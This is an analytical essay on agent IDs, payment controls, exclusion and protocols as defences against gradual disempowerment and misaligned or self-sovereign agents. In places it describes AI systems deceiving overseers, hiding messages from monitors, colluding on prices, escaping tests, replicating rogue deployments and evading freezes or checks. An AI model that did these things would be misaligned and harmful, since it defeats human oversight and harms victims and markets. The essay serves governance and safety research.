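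Stablecoins are a partial exception, because a company issues them. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins held at a particular address and has done so. An agent could avoid a freeze by exchanging its USDC for a coin with no issuer, such as bitcoin, before anyone linked the wallet to the agent.

Hadfield and colleagues think that extending identity checks across the whole economy would be burdensome and hard to do evenly. They suggest that AI companies could instead train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly tells them to use it. This would be cheap and would probably stop a well-behaved agent from using cryptocurrency on its own initiative, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from telling an agent to use it. Like law-following, it also depends on training that works, so it would fail with rogue agents, which are one of the main reasons for limiting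 payments.

Industry is moving in the other direction. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* describes x402 as a standard for autonomous commerce using stablecoins, and Google, Microsoft and American Express are among the companies that have joined the foundation. Their support could still help with safety if it brings more of these payments to regulated companies that can refuse or freeze them, though that will depend on the rules those companies adopt.

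### Refusing agents that don't identify themselves

Exclusion, in which counterparties refuse to deal with unidentified agents, could put pressure on operators whom no regulator can reach. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan gives the example of an online scam. The agent has to contact the victim and arrange a transfer of money, so it can't do any harm if everybody refuses to deal with it. He suggests that websites could enforce exclusion by setting the anti-bot software they already use to block any agent without a valid ID.

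A simple model shows when this would persuade an operator to register its agent. Suppose the agent's dealings with all counterparties are worth 100 to the operator, and being traceable costs the operator 30 in fees, lost privacy and the risk of having to pay for harm. If counterparties that account for 20 per cent of the value demand ID, the operator would lose 20 by staying unregistered, so it doesn't register. If they account for 50 per cent, it would lose 50, so it registers. The threshold in this example is 30 per cent of the value, regardless of the number of counterparties, so one large bank may count for more than a thousand small shops.

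The result also depends on how well the refusals work. In each row of the table, the counterparties that demand ID account for half of the value, and registering costs 30.

| Circumstances | Value the operator regains by registering | Does it register? |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal works | 50 | Yes |
| Half of unregistered agents pass as people | 25 | No |
| Refused agents find 60 per cent of the lost business elsewhere | 20 | No |
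| Half of these counterparties refuse registered agents too | 25 | No |

Some operators lose more than others by being traceable. The loss might be 5 for an honest shopping service and 90 for a scammer, who could go to prison. If half of an agent's value is behind ID checks that unregistered agents can't get past, the shopping service registers and the scammer doesn't. The scammer then loses half of his income, so exclusion can reduce harm even if it never persuades the worst operators to register. But the model assumes that an agent's value is spread over many counterparties, so it is of little use for an agent that needs only one careless counterparty.

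### What starts exclusion and what stalls it

A shop that refuses unregistered agents gives up sales, so it will refuse them only if they cost it more than they bring in. Suppose a shop earns $4 on each visit by an agent and loses $30 to each dishonest one. If ten in a hundred unregistered agents are dishonest, the average loss is $3, and the shop serves them all. Now suppose sixty of the honest agents register because their banks require it. Ten of the remaining forty are dishonest, so the average loss rises to $7.50 and the shop refuses them all. Here, the shop starts refusing unregistered agents once more than twenty-five honest ones have registered. Its refusal gives the remaining honest agents another reason to register, which makes other shops more likely to follow.

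Businesses with a lot to lose from a single bad agent, such as banks, are the most likely to start the process, but a law or a company that sets the rules for many websites could also start it. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that over 20 per cent of the web uses Cloudflare's network, including 36 per cent of the world's most visited websites. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. To become verified, an operator must represent itself honestly and not abuse its access, and Lee and Becker call the threat of losing this status "a deterrent with teeth". This verification doesn't necessarily identify a legal person, so it costs operators less than the traceability in the model but is also less useful to victims.

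The process could stall for several reasons, one being that a website can only refuse an agent it recognises. Chan and colleagues note that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines, tend to be unreliable, and an agent that uses its owner's browser and accounts can look much like the owner. Stricter checks would catch more agents but also inconvenience or turn away more people.

Competition is another obstacle, because a shop that refuses agents may lose their business to a rival. Large companies may also prefer ID systems that don't recognise each other's IDs. Chan and colleagues compare this to a restaurant that can't move its reviews from Yelp to Google. An operator would have to register with several systems, which would raise the cost of registering and make each registration less useful.

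Identification may also gain an agent little. Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare would, by default, block agents from pages with advertisements on new customers' websites. Even a verified agent would be blocked unless the website's owner allowed agents as a category. The policy makes sense for a publisher who earns money when people see adverts, but it weakens an honest operator's reason to identify its agent.

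Finally, exclusion is weak if a blocked operator can easily get a new identity, as it can with signed web requests. Counterparties could give new identities little access until they build a good record. That would make an old identity worth keeping, but it would also make it harder for small companies and new users to get access. Lee and Becker admit that a system based on trust may not extend "beyond the users who can afford to be identifiable".

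### When the shared rule is faulty

Exclusion depends on many counterparties using the same rules, and a mistake in those rules can affect all of them. The internet has had this problem with the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send traffic. The protocol doesn't verify these announcements, so when a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within Pakistan in 2008 and accidentally sent its routing information to other networks, YouTube went down worldwide. Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a version that checks announcements, because leaving a common protocol means losing traffic and switching helps only once many others have switched too.

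A shared protocol also lets engineers fix a fault in one place. MCP's July 2026 version closed a class of *mix-up attacks*, in which an attacker confuses an agent about which login service it is dealing with. The protocol now requires a check on who issued each login response, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026). The fix protects only those who install the new version. The same release guarantees at least twelve months between announcing a feature's removal and removing it. Companies need that time to adapt their software, but a feature found to be dangerous could stay in use for a year or more unless the maintainers made an exception.

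Agents can make shared faults worse because so many of them are copies, whereas a thousand human booking clerks would probably not all misread a message in the same way. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw in a specification can appear identically in every instance built from it, and that the resulting failures can spread faster than people can step in.

A site that checks many signatures may store the public keys it has fetched, and the draft for signed web requests requires it to store each key with the web address that published it. The draft warns that otherwise an attacker can publish a key at his own address and then sign requests that claim to come from another company. The site will find the key in its store, accept the signature and blame the other company for whatever the attacker does. That company can't detect or stop the impersonation, because the site never consults the company's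 real list of keys. The draft also lets a company such as Cloudflare check signatures on behalf of the websites it serves, and a mistake in those checks would affect all of them at once.

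## The case for infrastructure from gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risk

A faulty protocol can spread one mistake to thousands of agents, but agents can also do harm when all the software works as intended. People who treat agent infrastructure as central safety work start from that possibility. Several authors have each made part of their argument, which needs four premises in total.

1. Serious harm can come from many agents that each do roughly what their principals asked.
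2. Training one agent well does not settle how agents with different owners interact.
3. People can keep influence only over activity that they can see and assign to someone.
4. Standards that companies set early are hard to change later.

Most of the support for the first two premises comes from research on multi-agent risk, and the third comes from work on gradual disempowerment. The fourth is the reason to act soon.

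### Harm from obedient agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want. Agents *miscoordinate* when they share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. They are in *conflict* when their goals differ and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a shared lake, where no fisherman gains by holding back. Agents *collude* when they cooperate but we would rather they competed, as when sellers keep prices high together.

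One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Maria's sub-agent did much the same with sixty hotel rooms, and the damage grows when other people's agents do it too. Suppose Lisbon has 1,000 free rooms for a weekend and 200 travellers want one each. If every traveller's agent tries to hold ten, the first hundred agents take all the rooms and the other hundred travellers find nothing. On Friday the agents release 900 rooms, too late for most of the people who gave up. Each agent served its user, and an agent that held only one room would have given its user less choice and helped hardly anybody, since the other agents would have taken the rooms it left. Free cancellation is probably one of the many ordinary arrangements that, as Hammond and colleagues point out, work only because people are few and slow.

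The best evidence from outside the laboratory that pricing programs can learn to collude comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which the software raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets overall. They read this as strong evidence that the programs learned to collude, although it is an inference from prices. The programs were also far simpler than today's agents.

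Language models have done poorly at sharing resources in simulations. In the GovSim benchmark, groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of runs. When one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

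Higher petrol prices are far from an existential catastrophe, so the case for harm on that scale relies on Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that whole institutions can drift away from people's interests "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals", and they draw on economics and history to support this. The conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, is a position paper, a format for arguments rather than experimental results.

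*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether people would gradually lose so much power if AI systems were well aligned. It argues that if these systems do all the work but earn no wages, the income goes to their human owners. If they earn wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax the rest. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to strike a deal. The piece offers a guess that a world in which everybody loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

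That is a good argument against the claim that *everybody* would lose influence. But the critic also accepts that competition could leave most people powerless without anybody trying to seize power, which is nearly all the first premise requires. In such a world, identity binding through agent IDs would show who owned the agents, but owners who already dominated the state would have little to fear from a public record of their ownership.

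### Training agents one at a time

Hammond and colleagues tested for miscoordination by training one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A third model described road scenes to both. The two driver models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

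The result was close to inevitable, since the researchers had taught the models conflicting rules, but it still fairly illustrates the second premise. More training in their own conventions would not have helped the models. They needed a shared rule or a way to signal to each other what they were about to do.

Safety training can fail in a similar way. A strong model may refuse to write malicious software, while a weaker model may comply but lack the skill. An attacker can give the difficult, innocent-looking parts of the job to the strong model and the harmful parts to the weak one. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, single models produced vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 stripped of its safeguards together produced it 43 per cent of the time. The strong model's developer might find nothing to correct in that model's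 part of the work.

Better models will probably remove some of these failures. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating, because agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' goals and may get worse as agents become more skilled. Developers could also train agents to be less vengeful or less inclined to see every deal as a contest, but a company that sells agents has a reason to make them take the customer's side.

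The second premise also assumes that agents differ. If three companies supplied nearly all agents, many would deal with copies of themselves, and training one model well would make a large share of all dealings go well. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side normally does better by betraying the other. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should still cooperate with a close copy, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But sellers' agents that reasoned this way might also keep prices high without communicating.

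Infrastructure would help in some of these cases but not others. The drivers needed a protocol. The Lisbon hotels could have demanded deposits or capped the rooms each traveller could hold across the city, but to enforce a cap they would need to know which agents worked for the same person. A lake with a fishing quota needs a record of who caught what. But everybody already knew who owned the German petrol stations, so an ID would have added nothing. Changes to market rules are more promising there. For example, Hammond and colleagues cite research suggesting that coarser price steps, which stop sellers from making tiny adjustments, can obstruct collusion between algorithms.

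They nevertheless recommend agent IDs for monitoring and for building trust among agents, along with better communication protocols and ways to undo agents' actions. They expect companies to build whatever makes agents more useful, and therefore more profitable, but to neglect tools for monitoring and incident reporting, which may justify government support. The commercial protocols have matched this prediction fairly well so far.

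Their discussion of liability adds a reason to value incomplete tracing. Even when an investigator can link each of several agents to a person, a court must still divide the blame. Under *joint and several liability*, a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the people responsible, who must then pursue the others for their shares. The victim needs to identify only one of them who can pay. This wouldn't help when no agent's owner had broken a duty, as in the case of the Lisbon travellers.

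### What people need to see

Taken literally, the third premise is false today, since the buyer in the coffee example influences farmers and shippers she will never see. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this implicit influence, which people have because the economy and the state depend on them, from explicit influence such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The premise becomes more plausible in the future they fear, where implicit influence fades and people have to rely on laws, taxes, votes and ownership, because a government has to find an activity before it can tax or cap it.

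Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's own influence, and working out what it would mean to align a whole society. Their economic metrics include AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Their proposed limits include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI ownership of assets, and progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue.

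None of these proposals mentions agent IDs, so their connection to agent IDs is an inference. A government would need some way to tell AI activity from human activity to add up unsupervised AI spending or stop an AI system from owning shares. The table lists what each proposal would require and where the information might come from. The last column is also inference.

| Proposal | What somebody has to find out | Where the answer could come from |
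|---|---|---|
| Measure unsupervised AI spending | Which payments agents made, and whether a person approved them | Agent IDs and signed payment mandates |
| Restrict AI ownership of assets | Whether a person stands behind an account | Identity binding, plus checks by banks and share registers |
| Measure AI's share of major corporate decisions | Who really decided inside each firm | Internal logs, if outsiders may inspect them |
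| Measure AI's share of GDP | How much of each firm's output AI produced | Mostly company accounts and surveys |
| Tax AI-generated revenue | How much of each firm's revenue AI produced | Company accounts and tax audits |
| Measure how much popular culture people still make | Whether a person or an AI made each work | Labels or watermarks on the work |

Agent IDs are the natural tool for tracking spending and ownership, and logs for tracking decisions. The remaining proposals depend mainly on other sources. Measuring AI activity also requires less identification than enforcing rules about it. Statisticians could estimate AI spending from a sample of firms, as they estimate much else about the economy, without an ID for every agent. Enforcing a ban on AI-owned shares would require checking each account.

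Even a perfect record of payments could mislead. Maria's mandate shows that she approved €180 for a room, but not whether she thought about it. If people approve hundreds of purchases a week without reading them, the figures will show close supervision where there is almost none. Similarly, a complete log of what agents wrote may not show what they told each other. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 managed 26 per cent of the time to pass hidden messages to another model in ordinary-looking text without an equally capable overseer detecting them, although nobody had trained it to do so.

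Making activity visible can also shift power towards whoever can see it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, summarises ten views of gradual disempowerment collected by David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors. One is that information technology concentrates power through a feedback loop driven by *legibility*, roughly how easily an institution can see and record what people do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a related trap, in which people use one institution to restrain another and end up dependent on the first. For example, if the state redistributes the profits of AI, it gains leverage over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs. A national registry of agents could give the government similar leverage, because it would show what citizens' agents were doing just as the government came to need citizens less.

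One reply is to require full IDs only from the agents of companies and governments. That rule is weak against fraud but works better for preventing disempowerment, since companies and governments are the institutions that people are trying to keep control of. The two purposes call for rather different ID systems, so defenders of IDs should say which purpose they have in mind.

### Whether early standards last

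Hammond and colleagues compare infrastructure lock-in to that of social media, where a better new platform struggles because people's friends are on existing ones. They suggest minimum interoperability standards to reduce infrastructure lock-in. The slow repair of the Border Gateway Protocol also supports the fourth premise.

Other standards have proved easier to repair. Engineers added encryption to the web after it launched, though it took roughly two decades to become the norm. MCP's maintainers stopped mix-up attacks when the protocol already had thousands of servers. Most users lost nothing from these changes. An ID requirement, however, would take anonymity away from operators who benefit from it, and they would have more to lose once their businesses depended on anonymity. So the fourth premise seems stronger for accountability than for ordinary security fixes.

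However, if companies settle now on an ID that is tied to an account but not to a responsible person, that weakness could last as long as the one in internet routing.

The critique in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* favors waiting. It argues that a takeover might become apparent only when it was too late to respond, whereas a gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand the problem and use better AI to solve it. If everybody were losing out, they would also have a strong reason to act. But people who have lost their economic value may have lost the means to act. Waiting is also less attractive if the standards that would help are hard to add late.

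Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, indirectly criticises both sides of this exchange. He objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, and include only the kinds of feedback that make things worse. He expects people to mobilise for and against AI, and thinks the resulting conflict could divert or reverse the trend. But he also lists path dependence and lock-in among the mechanisms that shape how a technology spreads. If he is right, nobody can safely predict how people will use early standards, but a political movement against AI would have more options short of a ban if regulators could already identify agents and freeze their accounts.

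### Rules that buy time

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence may also fall behind countries that don't, and the most powerful economies could then be those where people matter least. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), Raymond Douglas, who led the paper with Kulveit, calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term". He says its success depends on finding legible barriers that are both useful and feasible. He describes work on indicators and barriers as the project he most wishes he could do but is making no effort to do.

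IDs and logs could delay the failure of a rule that firms will eventually ignore. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government fines any firm $10 million for letting an agent make large investments without human approval, and inspectors catch one offender in five each year. The expected fine is $2 million a year, so a firm obeys as long as breaking the rule would earn it less than that. If breaking the rule earns $1 million a year now and that amount doubles every year, firms start to ignore the rule after one year. If IDs and logs let inspectors catch four offenders in five, the expected fine rises to $8 million and the rule lasts three years instead of one. A larger fine would also make the rule last longer, but only if firms could afford to pay it.

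The value of those two years depends on what people do with them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. Douglas guesses that people may have to wait for early, aligned versions of very capable AI to work out how to align a civilisation. In that case, delay helps only if developers can align single systems well enough to trust their help, which depends on the research that infrastructure is meant to complement.

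### Making agents easier to trust

People are cautious with agents partly because agents make expensive mistakes. Rollback, escrow, insurance and reliable IDs all remove reasons for caution. Blycha and colleagues saw this as an argument for infrastructure, but anyone who fears gradual disempowerment could see it as an argument against, because a tool that makes firms comfortable with agents may speed up the replacement of people.

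Kulveit and colleagues cite a more concrete scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Companies automate their work to go faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals are faster too. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that needs no human workers or customers, and so has no commercial reason to protect people. Such a web would need agents that can find, check and pay one another.

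Part of the answer is that companies are building these connections anyway. A safety researcher who stayed away from payment protocols would hardly slow them down, and might leave them without limits or records. This is a good defence of work on incident reports or spending caps, which the market undersupplies, but a weaker defence of work on rollback. If commercial protocols lack a good way to reverse transactions, adding one may make delegation more attractive.

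These instruments therefore need to be assessed separately. Oversight layers, deposits and compulsory registration make agents more expensive to use. That could narrow a gap that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which employing people means paying for minimum wages, safety standards and social security, while using AI systems carries few equivalent costs. Rollback mostly lowers the cost of delegating to agents. Agent IDs do both, since they give a bank a reason to open an account for an agent and also let the bank freeze that account.

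*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that is truly aligned. On this view, faster delegation is a benefit as long as the AI really is aligned.

### A representative for everybody

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research would start instead with AI representatives. In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he argues that the problem would be mostly resolved if everyone had one that was competitive and aligned to them. It would invest their money as well as anyone else's was invested, and warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. People would need these representatives while they still had power to use.

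Greenblatt proposes mandatory interoperability. AI companies would have to give outsiders enough access to adapt and retrain their models, either directly or through secure third parties. Many firms could then compete to offer the version most loyal to its user. A separate layer of restrictions would block uses such as making bioweapons. Greenblatt also wants more public awareness, through transparency and frequent releases of new models. He gives low priority to open-source AI, tools that make people with AI more productive, and campaigns for redistribution. He says AI-enabled contracts and coordination would be good but seem tricky to advance now, which is about as close as he comes to discussing agent infrastructure.

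Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the proposal, and he worries more about misalignment than about this risk. But the proposal is a serious alternative to infrastructure, because it relies on the people who stand to lose influence and doesn't require a regulator to track every agent.

Jan Kulveit replied in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) that companies and states will have representatives too, and can afford stronger ones. Today a person who sues a large company can sometimes outsmart it, because the company also relies on human brains. This becomes less likely when a cheap model faces an expensive one. Companies also lose information and time because they consist of many people. AI would remove much of this handicap, because a company's agents could share information and act together, while the agents of millions of individuals would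 have different goals. Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, but he thinks representatives would help somewhat. The gradual disempowerment paper also recommends developing them.

Readers of Greenblatt's proposal objected that before AI is very capable, ordinary people with AI advisers would still face full-time lawyers and officials who have better advisers. Once AI is capable enough to make skill irrelevant, they added, people without jobs may have nothing left to bargain with. One commenter also expected governments to capture any system that distributed the representatives, for instance by requiring representatives to be loyal to laws the government could rewrite. Another answered that the powerful are many groups with opposing interests, which makes capture harder. Under Kulveit's post, a reader argued that representatives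 might coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not be the only ones with that advantage.

Researchers could settle part of this by having AI systems of unequal strength negotiate and measuring how much the weaker side loses. Kulveit says his group tried such experiments but scaled the work down to almost nothing for lack of funding.

Greenblatt's plan would probably need some of the infrastructure it seems to replace. A representative can't sell its user's shares or vote at a company meeting unless the other side can check that the user authorised it. If a government invited representatives to comment on a new law, it would have to know that ten thousand comments came from ten thousand people, because otherwise anybody with enough computing power could invent citizens and send a representative for each. Another reader of the proposal suggested strong proof of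 human identity for much the same reason, to give people a privileged status among a much larger number of agents.

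## The argument that a capable misaligned agent would avoid it

An AI representative that votes its user's shares benefits from proving whom it acts for, but a misaligned agent that plans to seize power gains nothing from such proof and has good reason to avoid giving it. This is the core of the objection from researchers focused on AI takeover, and the strongest version of that objection depends on five premises.

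1. The worst outcomes come from an AI system that knows the rules and wants to escape them.
2. Such a system can act without registering, or under somebody else's identity.
3. Its plan does not need the parties that check.
4. Fines and blacklists do not deter it.
5. The decisive events may happen inside the developer, where public infrastructure does not reach.

If all five premises are true, IDs, logs and access rules could greatly reduce fraud and accidents without reducing the worst danger. The full argument is a reconstruction, but most of its premises come from people who believe them, including some who are interested in building the infrastructure.

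### Where the premises come from

The best-known defenders of the idea that a misaligned AI would know the rules and wait are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI that far surpasses people. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* compares testing such a system to judging a candidate for high office by how he uses power in a board game while he knows you are watching. MIRI says even fairly dim people can manage the strategy "Lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power". Its leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. If the risk is that high, a measure that mainly prevents fraud matters very little.

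MIRI also gives the best argument that the system would not need anyone who checks agent IDs. Some economists expect even a vastly superior AI to keep trading with people, because a stronger party can still gain from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this stops being true when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one, as happened to horses when people invented cars. A superintelligent system could also prepare many routes to power at once and would need only one to work. MIRI makes this case about superintelligence in general, so applying it to agent IDs is an inference.

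Some people exploring ways to govern agents from outside support the claims about registration and deterrence. Tyler Cowen and Sonia Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (2026), ask whether agents would behave better if they had to hold money they could lose. They call an agent untethered when nobody can usefully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. They concede that some providers won't comply and that thieves steal credentials, so registration mostly catches "the agent that was mostly law-abiding to begin with". They also doubt that capital requirements would improve a misaligned agent's behavior, since it might edit its own instructions so that fines no longer influenced it.

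Agents might also pretend to be human users. John Fiske, who chairs a group on digital identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, an industry body, counts this among the biggest risks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without people knowing. The report draws no conclusion about public infrastructure, but a rogue deployment on the company's own computers would not have to go through a shop, a bank or a registry.

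### Average harm and the weakest link

Both sides can reason well from the same facts and reach opposite conclusions because they want different things from the infrastructure. People who want less fraud care about average harm, which falls with each counterparty that starts to check, while people who want to stop one determined agent care about the counterparties that still don't check.

Suppose 99 per cent of counterparties check, and an agent can try 100 of them independently. The chance that all 100 refuse it is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. So the agent has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't check.

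| Share of counterparties that check | Harm that remains if each bad agent tries one counterparty | Chance that one agent gets through in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% |

Raising the coverage of checks from zero to 90 per cent removes nine tenths of the average harm but barely hinders a determined agent. Raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent reduces average harm only slightly but cuts that agent's chance of finding a gap from 63 to 10 per cent. That last step is probably the hardest, because some of the gaps are deliberate. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, describes computing that anyone, even a program, can already buy without an account or the consent of any company or country.

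The 63 per cent figure applies only if the agent needs just one careless counterparty and any one will do. An agent planning a takeover would need counterparties that can supply what its plan requires. If it needs a careless computing supplier, a careless bank and a careless laboratory, and has an independent 63 per cent chance of finding each, it has only about a 25 per cent chance of finding all three.

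It also assumes that refusals carry no risk for the agent. Suppose each refusal has a 5 per cent chance of leading investigators to the agent in time to stop it. Each try then has a 1 per cent chance of getting through and about a 5 per cent chance of getting the agent stopped, so its chance of ever succeeding is about 17 per cent, even with unlimited tries. Reporting refusals therefore matters as much here as checking, but it helps only if somebody realises that the tries belong together. If an unknown agent tries a hundred shops and none of them reports a refusal, its chance of getting through at least once is still 63 per cent.

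### Agents that nobody owns

The calculation matters most for an agent with no owner whom a court could fine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines such an agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending resources without needing human involvement, and describes four levels leading to it.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
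|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws its access |
| 2 | Hold money and earn at least its running costs | The host shuts down the machine or closes the account |
| 3 | Start copies elsewhere faster than people remove them | Platforms change in ways it can't adapt to |
| 4 | Also change its own methods as conditions change | No single party can easily do so |

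An agent reaches the second level when its expected income covers the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder. They also cite a model whose maker puts its running cost at about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a full week. The comparison proves little because these are different systems and the $168 leaves out several of the other costs, but it suggests that the gap between income and costs need not be large for a simple business.

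Even so, Qu and colleagues say that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. In a benchmark they cite, agents completed only about 2.5 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard. That figure dates from 2025, and newer agents may do much better. Most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies. One example is Spore.fun, where language-model agents have held their own wallets and created successors since 2024. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) cites a study of Spore.fun that recorded some agents surviving and others dying out under real market pressure.

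People may also make agents self-sovereign on purpose. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, reported in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2026 that some people, a few of them well funded, have told him they intend to release swarms of such agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that mere computation can't be unsafe. Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, though he doesn't welcome them.

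### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, METR published an analysis of what it called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside human control would acquire money and computing power and make more copies of themselves. The analysis predates much of what agents can do today, so it is now best read as history. Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) presents a rogue replication scenario that branches off in mid-2026 from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario of AI progress, and is more chaotic.

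In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but they did not replicate themselves. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing, and that somebody else paid for every machine they used. Ball adds that they never copied their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which stayed on OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have found those computers and cut the power.

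It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the agents may have been unable to copy themselves, or copying may not have helped with what they were doing. According to an opinion piece in ITWeb, an organisation could already buy everything such an agent needs, so the remaining obstacle is procurement rather than research. That seems overstated, since an agent also has to earn enough to keep going and cope when its methods stop working. Qu and colleagues count long-term reliability and safe self-modification among the unsolved problems.

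### What an unowned agent has to buy

The claim that a misaligned agent can carry out its plan without dealing with anyone who checks on it is weakest for an escaped agent that must pay for its own computing. Ball points out that copying ordinary software costs almost nothing, whereas a frontier model needs a lot of computing each time it runs. Somebody has to supply the chips and electricity, and he considers this cost the only limit on replication that comes from the technology itself. Cowen and Pearson make the same point with an agent that only wants to read Proust all day, which needs no property or status but still needs computing.

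An agent could keep its savings in a currency people can't trace, but it would still have to convert some of that money to buy chips and power from people. Cowen and Pearson would therefore start by requiring credentials when agents buy computing. They also expect competition between agents to lower the price of agents' work and raise the price of computing, so many agents might earn barely enough to keep running.

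A registration rule can work even if some suppliers still sell to unregistered agents, as long as it raises the price of operating outside the system. Suppose an unregistered agent earns $30 a day and spends $20 on computing and $5 on everything else. Most suppliers then start to require registration, and the rest charge 30 per cent more. The agent's computing now costs $26 a day, its total costs are $31, and it slowly runs out of money.

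The same reasoning applies to populations of copies. A population lasts only if it makes new copies faster than people remove them. Suppose each copy starts another every ten days on average. If hosts take an average of twelve days to find and remove a copy, the population doubles about every six weeks. If they take eight, it halves about every four weeks. Registration for large purchases of computing could slow the copying, and shared incident reports could speed up the removal, so a fairly modest improvement in either could decide whether the population grows or dies out.

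Qu and colleagues say that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence", meaning that it can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. They add that even a few could do disproportionate damage. They are right that one host that never removes copies could keep a group alive. But a group confined to that host can grow only as large as the host's capacity and the group's income allow, so prevalence matters much more than they suggest.

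Early self-sovereign agents may also have a person behind them. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies share a wallet with their developer or send the developer part of their surplus. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents, because developers want the money. An investigator who follows the payments may find someone to hold responsible, even if the agent never registered.

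The need for money can also make an agent more dangerous. Ball expects ordinary online work to pay agents barely enough to keep running, and crime is among the activities that pay better. If fraud earned the agent in the example $60 a day, the extra $6 for computing would hardly matter. Shutting agents out of lawful work while victims remain poorly protected could therefore mean that most of the agents that survive are criminal.

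### Ball's proposal

That is why Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents and compares it to the war on drugs, which he thinks made the drug trade worse. He wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, like an American's lifelong Social Security number. In many transactions, an agent that works for a person would have to show whose it is. An agent that works for nobody would get its own identifier. If it committed crimes, companies would refuse to deal with it and someone with the authority would freeze its assets, while lawful agents could keep trading.

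Ball thinks some activities should require more than an identifier. He wants to limit unowned agents' purchases of property and use of physical machinery, and suggests that only an agent tied to a responsible human might be allowed to drive a bulldozer. People would also need identifiers, though he wants them to keep the right to speak anonymously. He would not allow anonymity for accounts with large amounts of computing power, or for orders of the synthetic DNA and RNA that a biologist could use to make a pathogen.

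The proposal from Hadfield and colleagues ties every registered agent to a principal, so an agent without one could not register. Ball's version identifies an unowned agent without tying it to anyone. A bank could look the agent up, but a victim could sue only the agent, and compensation would depend on how much of its money the authorities could freeze.

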